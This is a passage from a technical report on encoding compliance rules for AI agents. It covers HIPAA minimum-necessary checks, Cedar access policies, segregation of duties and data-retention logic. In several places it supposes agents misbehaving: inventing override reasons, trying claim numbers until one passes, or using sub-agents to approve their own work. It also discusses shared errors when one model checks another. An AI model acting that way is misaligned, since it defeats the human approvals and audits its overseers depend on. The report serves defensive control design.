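In the second case, the treatment ground fails whatever the purpose was, and there is no consent to replace it. In the third, consent is enough. Only the first case needs a person, and the program can remove everything it has already settled. What remains of the rule for this message is one condition:

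```
purp_in(second_opinion, treatment)
```

Garg and colleagues call the leftover formula the residual policy. They prove that it is equivalent to the original rule no matter how the log grows, and that it contains only conditions whose value is still unknown. The program also keeps a copy of the rule for messages not yet in the log. When new information arrives, the program runs again on the residual policy.

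The formula covers infinitely many possible messages, so a program that checked each one would never finish. PrivacyLFP avoids this by requiring each "for all" to include a restriction that the program can compute from the log. Here, the restriction limits the check to messages that somebody sent. It can't contain a subjective condition, because the program would then need a person's help to determine which messages to check.

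A value can be unknown because it is subjective, but also because the event lies in the future, the fact is stored in another hospital's system, or the log has gaps. The Datalog gate of Palumbo and colleagues treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If "unknown" is a third value, a missing consent record can instead lead to a question rather than a refusal.

Garg and colleagues designed the method to audit actions after they happen. It can also check each action as it happens if the policy contains no subjective conditions or future duties and the program has all the relevant past logs. For other policies, a gate could adapt the method by holding the call and sending the leftover formula, in plain words, to whoever must approve the call. The approver would then see one question about second opinions rather than the whole rule.

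The Privacy Rule has 84 clauses about transmitting information. Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle every condition in 17 of them (20%), at least 80% of the conditions in another 24 (29%), and less than 80% in the remaining 43 (51%).

These are the researchers' own estimates, and they assume that senders tag and label messages in machine-readable form. They also count conditions, not cases. A clause with nine objective conditions and one subjective one is 90% automatic by this measure, but it could still require a person in nearly every case if the result usually depends on the subjective one. The 20% figure is far below the 74% that Hong and colleagues found for written operating policies. The two studies measured different things, but one would expect a gap in that direction because Garg and colleagues started from the regulation itself.

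In another of Garg and colleagues' examples, a records department must respond to a patient's request for their own information at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. The program can check who replied and when. It cannot check whether an earlier reply was feasible or, if the reply is free text, whether it contains what the patient wanted. According to Pennic, the new rule cuts the limit to 15 calendar days, with one possible extension of 30 days, and requires a reply "as soon as practicable". An engineer can quickly encode the new limit and the extension, but a person still has to judge whether a reply came "as soon as practicable", just as they did with "earliest feasible time".

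### Why purpose is hard to observe

The minimum necessary depends on the purpose for which the information is used or disclosed, and so do many of the rule's exceptions. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, point out that earlier enforcement methods all assumed someone had already labelled each action with its purpose. Assigning that label is the difficult part, because a doctor can perform the same actions for different purposes and an auditor sees only the actions.

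The paper's main example is a doctor who takes an X-ray at a hospital and forwards the patient's record for a specialised test at a private practice that the doctor owns. The doctor's stated purpose is diagnosis, which HIPAA allows, but the purpose could also be profit, and the log entry would be the same in both cases.

Tschantz and colleagues count an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. This definition sometimes lets an auditor rule a purpose out. If the doctor had sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice would have had nothing to analyse, so the transfer could not have been for diagnosis. Nor could it have been for diagnosis if the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, because the doctor would have reached the diagnosis without the transfer. Tschantz and colleagues call an action redundant if the remaining steps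 would have achieved the goal without it.

Asking whether an action is redundant is a better test than asking whether it is necessary. If a doctor must consult one of two equally good specialists, neither consultation is necessary, because the other would do. Yet whichever consultation takes place is for diagnosis, because removing it from that sequence of actions would leave the doctor without a diagnosis.

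To turn this into a calculation, they model the doctor's choices as a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning when outcomes are uncertain. The value of following a plan from a given state is:

```
V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s' | s, a) × V(s')
```

Here s is the current state, such as the patient's condition and the tests done so far, and a is the action that the plan selects. The reward r measures how well that action serves the purpose. The sum runs over the possible next states s', weighting the value of each by its probability P, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The auditor computes the optimal plans for treatment, which are those with the highest value, and leaves out any with redundant actions. If none of the remaining plans includes the doctor's action, the action was not for treatment.

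The test can rule out a purpose but can't confirm one. If an optimal plan for treatment includes the action, the person may have acted for treatment, but they may also have acted for profit. An auditor can therefore prove some violations of a rule that allows access only for listed purposes, but can never prove compliance. The method also needs a model of how much each medical test improves a diagnosis, which few hospitals could build for more than a handful of decisions. It is harder still to apply when people have several purposes at once, a case Tschantz and colleagues don't fully solve.

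A hospital cannot have a doctor redo past work without an X-ray to see whether it was needed, but it can rerun a billing agent on past claims with one field removed and compare the results. If the claims come out the same, the field was redundant. The hospital should test the fields in sequence, keeping each redundant field out while it tests the rest. If it restored each field before testing the next, two fields that could each supply the same code would both look redundant, and the agent could lose both.

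### Emergency override and explanations

Hospital data often lags behind care. An unconscious patient may reach the emergency department before anyone has recorded which doctor is responsible, and a permission check that requires a recorded doctor-patient relationship would deny the doctor access. Many hospital systems therefore include an emergency override, often called "breaking the glass". The doctor gives a reason and sees the record at once, and the system flags the access for later review.

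When software cannot decide whether a condition is met, an override lets a person decide and records the decision. This works only if overrides are rare enough for somebody to review them. If staff on a busy ward have to override the system for ordinary work, reviewers will find it hard to spot an improper access among the many legitimate ones.

A person, not the agent, should control the override, because an agent can make up a reason as easily as it can fill in a purpose field. A clinical agent could ask the doctor on duty to approve emergency access. A billing agent doesn't need an override because it doesn't handle emergencies.

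Later review is easier if software first sets aside accesses that have an ordinary explanation. In explanation-based auditing, a program searches the hospital's other data for an event that links the employee to the patient, such as an appointment, a test order or a referral. Accesses without a link go to a human auditor. The commercial tools that Garg and colleagues described in 2011 searched access logs and flagged possible violations, but did not help auditors decide which were real.

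An explanation of this kind shows that a clinician has a relationship with the patient, but not why the clinician opened the record. A doctor who has an appointment with a neighbour can read the neighbour's old psychiatric notes out of curiosity, and the appointment will still explain the access. A missing link between clinician and patient doesn't prove misuse either, because a nurse covering a colleague's shift may not appear in any order or appointment. The method is therefore better at choosing which accesses to review than at deciding which to block.

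When an agent has a narrow job, a hospital can require an explanation before the access instead of after it. In the billing rule, the open claim already serves as that explanation.

### A fuller rule for the billing agent

The earlier billing rule gave the agent one section of the record if the patient had an open claim. Suppose the hospital's privacy officer now writes a more careful policy:

- The agent may read the procedure codes, service dates and insurance details of the visit being billed, while the hospital is preparing, correcting or appealing the claim.
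- It may open the records of at most 60 patients an hour.
- If it needs other fields for a current claim, a billing supervisor decides.
- The gate refuses any request about a patient without a current claim.

An engineer might encode the part that needs no approval like this in Cedar:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"billing",
  action == Action::"read_record",
  resource is PatientRecord
)
when {
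  resource.open_claims.contains(context.claim) &&
  ["procedures", "service_dates", "insurance"]
    .containsAll(context.fields) &&
  context.patients_this_hour <= 60
};
```

The first condition ties the patient to a claim. The claim number should come from the hospital's work queue, which assigned the task, and not from the model, which could try numbers until one worked. The second condition allows the call only if every field it requests is on the permitted list. A call with an empty list of fields also passes, and if the database tool treats that as a request for everything, the gate will release the full record. The connector therefore has to replace an empty list with the names of all the fields before the gate evaluates the call.

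The third condition limits how many patients the agent can look up. Each call concerns a single patient, but an agent with a thousand open claims could copy a large part of the database one permitted call at a time. Cedar doesn't count patients across calls, so the surrounding software has to supply the number, including the patient in the current call. The limit of 60 is a guess about a normal workload, and nothing in the regulation supports it over 50 or 80. The cap limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't make any single access more necessary.

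A second rule, for requests that go to the supervisor, keeps the claim condition and the hourly cap, drops the list of fields and names the approver. If an insurer wants the surgeon's notes before it pays for the knee operation, the gate holds the call until the supervisor decides whether those notes are reasonably necessary to answer the insurer. The supervisor can take into account that the hospital may rely on the insurer's request, if that is reasonable, because the insurer is itself a covered organisation. If the same request arrives every week, the hospital can write a protocol for it and set the gate to allow it.

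Psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps apart from the main record to document counselling sessions, need a separate forbid rule. The HIPAA rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require the patient's authorisation for almost any use of these notes, and billing is not among the exceptions. The forbid rule should block the agent from them unless the hospital has a valid authorisation, and the supervisor's approval should not override it. A rule that matches the word "psychiatric" would block too much, because some psychiatric entries in the main record don't have this special protection.

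### One wrong refusal and one wrong permission

The Cedar rule looks like a fair version of the policy, but it contains two encoding errors.

Suppose the insurer rejects the knee claim because of a wrong date, and the hospital decides to appeal. The agent requests the service dates, which the policy allows during an appeal. But the hospital's claims system marks a claim as closed as soon as the insurer rejects it, so the claim is no longer in open_claims and the rule does not match. The supervisor's rule has the same condition, so the gate refuses the call without asking anyone. The engineer took "open" to mean that work on the claim was continuing, but in the claims system it means that the insurer has not yet decided. Extending the condition to cover claims under correction or appeal would fix this.

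The rule wrongly permits a request earlier, when the agent prepares the original claim. The agent requests the field "procedures" for a patient with an open claim, and all three conditions hold. The database returns every procedure in the patient's history, including electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment, from ten years ago. The policy covered only the visit being billed, but the engineer encoded only the patient, the claim and the fields. To correct the rule, the hospital needs a tool that retrieves a single visit, or a gate that removes the other visits from the response before the model receives it.

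The hospital will probably discover the refusal quickly, because the appeal stalls and someone has to find out why. The wrong permission is harder to notice, because the claim contains the right code, the insurer pays, and the log shows a billing agent reading a billing field for a patient with an open claim. An audit based on explanations would also approve the access, since the open claim explains it. To find the error, someone would have to compare what the database returned with what the claim used.

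## Can segregation of duties be encoded when agents do the work?

Segregation of duties is in one way easier to encode than the minimum-necessary rule, because a gate has to check who performed each step of a transaction but not why. Accounting systems usually record who performed each step. When agents do the work, the difficult part is determining who that was, because employees can share an agent or start several each.

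### Where the duty comes from

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*15 USC 7262*) requires companies that file annual reports with the US securities regulator to include a report on internal control. In that report, management must state its responsibility for adequate control over financial reporting and assess whether that control was effective at the end of the year. The section doesn't list any duties that a company must keep separate.

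Auditors who examine management's assessment follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. They test whether the company's controls give reasonable assurance that its accounts are reliable. *AS 2201* notes that a small company may have too few accounting staff to segregate duties. Such a company can use alternative controls, and the auditor then evaluates whether those work. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the audit profession, lists segregation of duties among many control activities, including approvals, reconciliations and reviews of performance.

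Each company therefore writes its own list of incompatible duties, much as a hospital writes its own list of who needs which information. In *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, Ferroni (2016) describes the most common starting point, which is to separate four duties: authorising a transaction, having custody of the asset, recording the transaction and verifying it. An employee who both holds the cash and keeps the cash records could steal some and hide the theft. The company's list is the source rule for a gate. If the list omits an important pair of duties, the company's control may be inadequate even if the gate enforces the list perfectly.

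### Static and dynamic separation

Computer scientists usually call the principle separation of duty. Clark and Wilson's 1987 model of commercial data security made it one of two main defences against fraud and error. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the usual reason for it. Someone who can both create and approve purchase orders can approve a fake one and keep the money. If different people must do the two steps, they have to conspire to commit the fraud, and a conspiracy is more likely to be discovered.

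Under static separation, nobody may hold both permissions. An administrator can check this when assigning permissions, before any transaction starts. Simon and Zurko consider it too rigid for most organisations, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both permissions but not use both on the same transaction, so two clerks can approve each other's invoices. A gate can enforce this only if it has a record of who performed the earlier steps.

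Some systems use a weaker rule, also called "dynamic", that only stops a user from activating both roles in the same login session. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, point out that the user can log out, log in again with the other role and finish the task alone. This rule would work especially poorly for agents, which may start a new session for every task.

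Static separation can also fail when someone changes jobs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Bob orders goods and then moves to a job authorising payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can now authorise payment for his own order. The company can prevent this by finishing or cancelling Bob's open orders before it changes his permissions, or by keeping a history for those orders.

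Li and colleagues also define a general form of static separation, in which a task with n steps must need at least k people. In other words, no group of k − 1 people may hold all n permissions between them:

```
FORALL u_1, ..., u_(k-1).
  NOT ( {p_1, ..., p_n} SUBSET OF
        perms(u_1) UNION ... UNION perms(u_(k-1)) )
```

Here each u is a user, each p is a permission the task requires, and perms(u) is the set of permissions u holds. With k = 2, the formula gives the simplest rule, that no single user can complete the task.

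### Four steps and three people

Suppose that a company pays a new supplier in four steps: create the supplier, enter the invoice, approve it and pay it. Its policy has two parts. The four steps must need at least three people, and nobody may both enter and approve an invoice. Three employees hold these permissions:

| Employee | Create supplier | Enter invoice | Approve invoice | Pay invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
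| Maria, purchasing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tom, accounts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ruth, finance manager | No | No | Yes | No |

Both parts hold. Maria and Tom cannot approve, Maria and Ruth cannot enter or pay, and Tom and Ruth cannot create a supplier.

Then an administrator lets Ruth create suppliers while Maria is on holiday. Nobody can both enter and approve an invoice, so a check for that pair still finds nothing wrong. But Tom and Ruth now hold all four permissions between them, which breaks the three-person rule. A list of forbidden pairs would reveal the problem only if it also paired creating a supplier with approving an invoice.

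With dynamic separation, Ruth could cover for Maria and still approve invoices from other suppliers. The rule might look like this in Cedar:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"approve_invoice",
  resource is Invoice
)
when {
  resource.entered_by == principal ||
  resource.supplier.created_by == principal
};
```

The symbol "||" means "or", so the gate blocks an approval by anyone who entered the invoice or created its supplier. Cedar keeps no history, but this rule doesn't require one, because the accounting system stores the first name on the invoice and the second on the supplier record. To enforce the three-person rule in the same way, the gate would count the different people named on the supplier, the invoice, the approval and the payment before it released the money.

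Ruth's approval should also cover only the invoice she saw. If somebody changes the supplier's bank account afterwards, the payment needs a new approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) builds this condition into a gate for agents, which ties each approval to the exact content that will run and lets the agent use that approval only once.

### What checking costs

Li and colleagues prove that checking the general form directly is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. The amount of computation grows quickly with k. In a company with 1,000 employees, a program can test a two-person rule by checking each employee once. A three-person rule involves 499,500 pairs, which is still easy for a computer, but a six-person rule involves more than eight trillion groups of five. A small rule like the one for Maria, Tom and Ruth is easy to check.

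Many systems simplify the problem by forbidding pairs of roles, for example by not letting anyone be both an accounts clerk and a finance manager. A program can quickly check whether anybody holds a forbidden pair. Checking that the list of pairs achieves the company's aim is harder, because that depends on which permissions each role contains. If one role contains all four permissions, no list of forbidden pairs will help. Li and colleagues prove that this second check is also coNP-complete, even for a two-person rule with simple pairs of roles, though general-purpose logic solvers often handle such problems well in practice. The company needs to repeat the second check whenever it changes the list of pairs or what a role contains. Once the list has passed, the company needs only the quick check when it gives someone a new role.

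Newer access models have not removed the difficulty. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied Next Generation Access Control, the attribute-based standard that Booth and colleagues list as suitable for agents. They show that its safety problem, deciding whether somebody could end up with access they should not have, is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Under further assumptions, their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but it runs close to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes.

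### Conflict rules in company accounting systems

Companies already run segregation-of-duties checks on their employees' accounts. Wolf and Gehrke (2009), in *Continuous Compliance Monitoring in ERP Systems*, describe a project by the audit firm PwC that covered more than 60 installations of accounting and business software. An extract from the client's rules covers five activities and marks five of the ten possible pairs as conflicts. For example, maintaining supplier records conflicts with processing supplier invoices, because a person with both permissions could invent a supplier and bill the company.

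The team then had to translate each activity into the permissions of each system. In one product, "process vendor invoices" corresponded to 12 entries. Some were enough on their own to let a user process invoices, while others were enough only in combination, such as the permission to enter an invoice and the permission to process it. A rule that treats every entry as sufficient will raise false alarms, and one that requires all 12 will miss real conflicts. Wolf and Gehrke recommend that people with long experience of the system do the translation, and that someone independent check both the original and the translated rules.

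*Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Cross-System SoD Monitoring Using SAP GRC* (Pandya, 2022) reports that similar work took about ten months at a development bank. The bank's software came with rules for one vendor's finance and purchasing systems, but the team had to write its own rules to find conflicts involving the bank's treasury, loan and payment systems. The team also had to correct some user IDs by hand because they didn't follow the bank's standard and the software didn't recognise them. Otherwise, the software could have treated one person with two unconnected IDs as two people.

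False alarms have several causes. In an example from ISACA's *Using Microsoft Office in Analyzing SAP SoD and Beyond*, a user appears to have the "create vendor" permission, although the company has restricted that user to reading. Other false alarms come from how a company describes its work. Ferroni discusses an accountant who compares an invoice with the order before sending it to a manager. This formally counts as a verification duty on top of the accountant's recording duty, but segregation is meant to produce such checks. Ferroni's project merged such small activities into larger ones, which removed many but not all of the false conflicts.

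A company's first scan may report thousands or even millions of conflicts, according to *When to Use Organization Rules and Reporting in Compliance Calibrator*, from the trade publication Mastering SAP. These totals can exaggerate the work needed, since one badly designed role with 500 members may produce 500 conflicts that a single change would fix. But changing a role also changes people's jobs, and Wolf and Gehrke warn that a redesign can disrupt established routines.

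If separation is impractical, a company can leave the conflict in place and add a compensating control, such as an independent review of every payment the employee makes. Ferroni's project listed more than 80 potential conflicts with their compensating controls. Under AS 2201, such a control reduces the severity of a weakness only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. A manager who glances at total spending once a quarter would probably not notice one false invoice a week. *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, by the audit firm BDO, advises companies to rank conflicts by risk so that they don't spend equal effort on all of them.

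A review can also search completed transactions for problems, such as invoices that the same person entered and approved. *Identifying the Absence of Effective Internal Controls* argues that manual testing of controls either becomes inefficient as systems grow more connected and produce more data, or requires technical knowledge that few auditors have. Manual testing will become even less efficient if agents process more transactions than employees did.

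Wolf and Gehrke, Ferroni and Pandya all write as practitioners, and none of them reports what share of alerts were false or how much fraud the rules prevented. Their experience is good evidence of what it takes to build conflict rules, but weak evidence of the rules' benefits.

### Whose identity does an agent carry?

Suppose Tom and Ruth start using the same agent. On Monday it enters an invoice on Tom's behalf, and on Tuesday it approves that invoice on Ruth's behalf. If the agent has one account for all its work, that account holds both permissions. A static rule reports a conflict, and the Cedar rule above blocks the approval.

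If the agent instead logs in as whichever employee it is serving, the records show that Tom entered the invoice and Ruth approved it. Whether two people really took part depends on what Ruth did. If she read the invoice and told the agent to approve it, the agent only passed on her decision. If she told it to clear her approval queue, the agent used her name to approve an invoice it had entered itself.

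The gate therefore needs to know both the agent and the employee. Identity and delegation mechanisms for agents can establish who is acting and limit the access that an agent receives from somebody else, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. With that information, the condition in the Cedar rule could become:

```
when {
  resource.entered_by == principal ||
  resource.entered_for == context.acting_for ||
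  resource.supplier.created_for == context.acting_for
};
```

The principal is now the agent, and `acting_for` is the employee whose task it is doing. The first line stops an agent from approving an invoice that it entered, whoever it is now working for. The second stops Tom from entering an invoice through one agent and approving it through another. The third does the same for suppliers. The platform must supply the employee's name as well as the agent's identity.

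This rule also blocks Ruth's genuine approval if she sends it through the shared agent. She can instead approve the invoice on a separate screen that the agent cannot operate, like the one approvers use to decide held calls. The log then shows that Ruth made the decision herself, but not how carefully she read the invoice.

The agent's permissions should also change with the task. An agent that permanently holds the combined permissions of ten employees may be able to complete every step of a payment, even if no single employee can. While it works for one employee, it should be able to do no more than that employee can, and usually less.

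### Do sub-agents count as separate people?

Many agents can start other agents and divide a task among them. If Tom's agent starts one sub-agent to create a supplier, another to enter the invoice and a third to approve it, the log may show three different accounts. A gate that only compares account names would count them as three separate actors.

A version of this problem existed in computer security long before language models, because one user could have several principals, the identities under which a system recognises that user. Simon and Zurko wrote that organisations must separate duties between users, "not just principals", and suggested grouping all the principals that belong to one user. A gate for agents can do the same by tracing each sub-agent back to the employee who started the chain. All three sub-agents then count as Tom, so the gate refuses the approval.

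Jing warns that without this step, separation turns into self-approval wherever agents can approve one another. Microsoft's guidance describes an arrangement that faces this risk, in which one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it.

Tracing the chain also keeps the checks manageable, because sub-agents count as the employee behind them and the number of users stays the same. If every sub-agent counted as a new user, the list of users would change with each task, and the company would have to recheck its static rules each time.

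Some agents, such as one that starts every night on a schedule, don't act on behalf of a particular employee. A cautious company could treat all such agents as a single actor. Ferroni notes that companies can separate duties between departments or legal entities as well as between individuals, which suggests a less strict option. The purchasing department's agent could enter invoices and the finance department's agent could check them. This separates the duties only if different people control the two agents' instructions and permissions. An administrator who can change both agents can control the whole transaction without appearing in it.

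### Are two copies of one model independent checkers?

Suppose the company satisfies the rules about identity by having one agent prepare payments on Tom's behalf and another check them on Ruth's, with both agents running on the same model. The second agent might catch some of the first agent's errors, but how many depends on how often the two make the same ones.

Suppose the first agent misreads 100 of 10,000 invoices, and the second would miss 5% of errors if they were spread at random. Five bad invoices would get through. But if both agents misread the same confusing layout, most of the 100 could get through, even though each agent is 99% accurate on its own.

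Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

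Using models from different suppliers reduces shared errors only modestly. After allowing for the other factors the researchers measured, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from questions with a faulty answer key, where good models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong.

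Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An agent that approves another agent's work could likewise approve errors it would have made itself.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors when it compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

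*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions, which are closer to compliance work. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. If a company had acted only on unanimous answers and sent every disagreement to a person, at most 1.6% of the questions could have led to a wrong action, but that person would have had many cases to decide. This suggests that a second model is more useful for raising objections than for confirming that a payment is correct.

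None of these studies tested models on invoices, and the named models in the forecasting study are well behind those of late 2026. A company can measure the overlap on its own work. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a simple ratio:

```
shared errors = both wrong, with the same answer
                --------------------------------
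                    at least one model wrong
```

Suppose two agents read old invoices for which the company knows the right answers. The first is wrong on 100 and the second on 80. Both are wrong on 50, and on 40 of those they give the same wrong answer. At least one agent is wrong on 130 invoices, so the ratio is 40 to 130, or 31%. A more direct figure for payment control is that 40 of the first agent's 100 errors would pass a check that only compares the two answers.

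### Who should give the second approval?

The case for a human approver rests partly on deterrence. Simon and Zurko's argument depends on each participant having something to lose if the fraud is discovered. A second copy of a model does not face dismissal or prosecution, and a false invoice that deceives one copy may well deceive the other.

A person can also find out things that are not in the documents. Clark and Wilson argued that computers normally have no direct way to verify that their records match the outside world, so companies check this indirectly by giving different parts of a transaction to different people. A warehouse worker, for example, knows whether the goods arrived. A second model reading the same scanned invoice has no more information than the first.

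AS 2201 is also easier to apply to a human approver than to an agent. It directs auditors to test whether controls would work if operated by "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence". Ruth's job description and training are evidence of both. It is less clear what evidence would show that an agent has the authority to approve a payment.

A human approver can still be a weak control. An approver who spends one minute on each of 400 invoices a day needs six hours and 40 minutes. One who sees only the agent's summary will approve whatever errors it repeats. Approvers need access to the order and the delivery record, and enough time to check them and refuse the invoice if necessary.

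Automated checks can cover every payment. A short program can compare the invoice with the order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details, without errors from fatigue or from misreading an unusual sentence. Under AS 2201, automated controls are generally expected to carry less risk than those that rely on an individual, provided that the company's general IT controls are effective, including those over who can change the program.

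That reasoning applies well to a fixed program, but less clearly to a language model that acts as the approver. The standard also lists a control's complexity and the importance of the judgements it requires as factors that affect its risk, and a model that interprets invoices makes many such judgements. A company that wants its auditor to accept the model as an automated control should expect to show how often the model makes mistakes, and whether it makes them on the same invoices as the agent it checks.

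For routine payments, the fixed program is the better independent check because its data come from outside the agent and it doesn't share the model's misreadings. A person should decide cases the program cannot settle, such as a first payment to a new supplier, a change of bank account or an invoice without a delivery record. A second model can read all the documents and send more cases to that person, but should not release a payment by itself. Its errors can then delay payments or waste the approver's time, but the company doesn't depend on it to stop a bad payment. The gate, not the agent, should choose the approver. Clark and Wilson suggested random selection, so that anyone planning a fraud could not know in advance whose help they would need.

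A firm with one accountant and a dozen agents is then much like the small company in the auditing standard. It cannot create a second person by starting another agent, but it can use alternative controls. For example, the owner could approve new suppliers personally and compare the bank statement with the delivery records each month. With a monthly comparison, the owner would find a false payment only after the money had gone, so the owner might also limit what the agents can pay without approval.

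## Can data-retention law be encoded?

Retention law should be easier to encode than the minimum-necessary standard or segregation of duties, because much of it consists of dates. A program can work out that an invoice is two years old without knowing why an agent wants to delete it. But a permission check can only block deletions, and the law also requires many records to be deleted by a certain date.

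### Floors, ceilings and holds

A retention floor is the earliest date on which an organisation may delete a record. For US securities brokers, many floors come from Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4, which appears in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. A broker must keep communications about its business for at least three years, and records of a customer's account terms for at least six years after the account closes. It must keep reports on unusual account activity for at least 18 months, and its articles of incorporation for as long as the firm exists.

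HIPAA requires compliance documents, such as a hospital's privacy policies, to be kept for six years from the day they were created or the day they were last in effect, whichever is later. A policy written in 2015 and replaced in 2024 must therefore be kept until 2030. This rule does not cover medical records in general, whose minimum retention period depends mainly on state law. An engineer who applied the six-year figure to patient charts could delete some of them too early.

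A retention ceiling is the latest date by which an organisation must delete a record. Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data for no longer than is necessary for its purpose, a principle known as storage limitation. Article 17 adds a right to erasure. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a review by the European Data Protection Board, lists six grounds for a request, including that the data are no longer necessary or that the person has withdrawn consent. An organisation can refuse under Article 17(3) if it needs the data for one of five reasons:

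- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, or an official task
- public health
- archiving, research or statistics
- legal claims

A legal hold suspends the deletion of records relevant to a lawsuit or an investigation. It usually has no end date. In US litigation it can begin before anyone has filed a claim, once the organisation can reasonably foresee one, so a lawyer may need to determine even the starting date.

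### The logic of deletion

Once somebody has established the dates, the logic for a record r is short:

```
latest_floor(r)      = the latest floor that applies to r
earliest_ceiling(r)  = the earliest ceiling that applies to r

may_delete(r, today) = today >= latest_floor(r)
                       AND NOT on_hold(r, today)
must_delete_by(r)    = earliest_ceiling(r)
conflict(r)          = latest_floor(r) > earliest_ceiling(r)
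```

If a record falls under both a three-year and a six-year minimum retention period, the organisation must keep it until the later one ends. If maximum retention periods also apply, the organisation must delete the record by the end of the earliest one. When the last minimum ends after the first maximum, no deletion date complies with every rule, and the organisation needs an exception that removes one of those dates.

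A legal hold works like a minimum retention period whose end date is not yet known. Some minimum periods also have unknown end dates because they depend on a future event, such as six years after the closure of an account that is still open. In both cases, the software has to treat the record as not yet deletable. If it took a missing closing date to mean that no minimum period applied, an agent could delete the agreements of every current customer.

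Some minimum retention periods also have an ambiguous starting point. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep certain account information until six years after the account's closure or the date the information was "collected, provided, replaced, or updated", whichever is earlier. If a customer gave an address in 2016 and replaced it in 2017, the retention period for the old address has at least two possible starting dates. The engineer must either have a lawyer choose between them or use the later one as a precaution.

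### One customer record from 2016 to 2026

Suppose a New York broker serves customers in France and is subject to both Rule 17a-4 and the GDPR. Claire, who lives in Lyon, opens an account and signs an agreement setting out its terms. The broker's retention schedule requires deletion within 30 days after the last minimum retention period or legal hold ends. The 30-day limit is the broker's own interpretation of the GDPR's storage limitation principle.

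| Date | Event | Latest floor | Earliest ceiling | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2016 | Claire opens the account | Not yet known | None | Refuse deletion |
| 15 June 2018 | Claire closes the account | 15 June 2024 | 15 July 2024 | Refuse deletion |
| 10 January 2024 | Claire requests erasure | 15 June 2024 | 10 February 2024, if the request is valid | Refuse deletion, restrict use, ask a lawyer |
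| 2 May 2024 | Former customers sue over fees, and the agreement is evidence | Not known, because of the hold | 15 July 2024 | Refuse deletion |
| 15 July 2024 | The schedule's deadline arrives | Not known, because of the hold | 15 July 2024, unless the lawsuit justifies keeping the record | Refuse deletion, ask a lawyer |
| 20 September 2026 | The broker's lawyers release the hold | Passed | 20 October 2026 | Delete |

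The program can detect the conflict in January 2024 by comparing two dates, but it cannot resolve the conflict. If French law had imposed the six-year duty, the broker could refuse Claire's request under the exception for legal obligations. But that exception covers only EU and member-state law, and the SEC's rule is American. The broker's lawyers might argue instead that keeping records for US regulators was one of the original purposes, so the agreement is still necessary and Claire has no ground for erasure yet. The French regulator might disagree. The table assumes that the lawyers refuse the request on this argument, so the ceiling returns to 15 July.

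While the lawyers decide, the software should refuse to delete the agreement, because nobody can undo a deletion. But keeping the agreement in ordinary use could breach the GDPR. The EDPB suggests restricting the data under Article 18 when an organisation needs time to assess a request. A gate suits this because it can stop any agent from reading the agreement while still letting the legal team see it.

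The July 2024 deadline raises a similar question. The legal-claims exception in Article 17(3) covers only the data necessary for those claims. The agreement is probably necessary, but a copy of Claire's passport in the same folder may not be, so a hold on the whole folder could preserve too much.

### From refusing deletions to ordering them

A gate can enforce the refusals in the table. Rule 17a-4 also allows brokers to keep electronic records in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, which protects a floor even if an agent gets around the gate. The alternative is a system that records every change and deletion, with enough information to re-create the original. Non-erasable storage is safer for floors, but it would prevent the broker from deleting Claire's agreement early if its lawyers accepted her request.

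When the hold ends in September 2026, neither method triggers a deletion. If no agent requests one, the agreement stays in the database and the broker misses its deadline, even though no one has made a forbidden call. A retention ceiling, like any duty with a deadline, needs software that can itself order the required action.

Researchers at ETH Zurich, including Basin, Hublet and Krstić, have built several systems with that power. They write the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "once". Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, encode the right to erasure roughly like this:

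```
ALWAYS ( FORALL user, data.
  deletion_request(user, data) IMPLIES
  WITHIN 30 DAYS delete(user, data) )
```

The paper's tool, WhyEnf, first checks that the system lets it cause a deletion, which this rule requires. In the paper's example, a request arrives on day 10. The tool checks the obligation again before each new day begins, and orders the deletion on day 40, the last day allowed.

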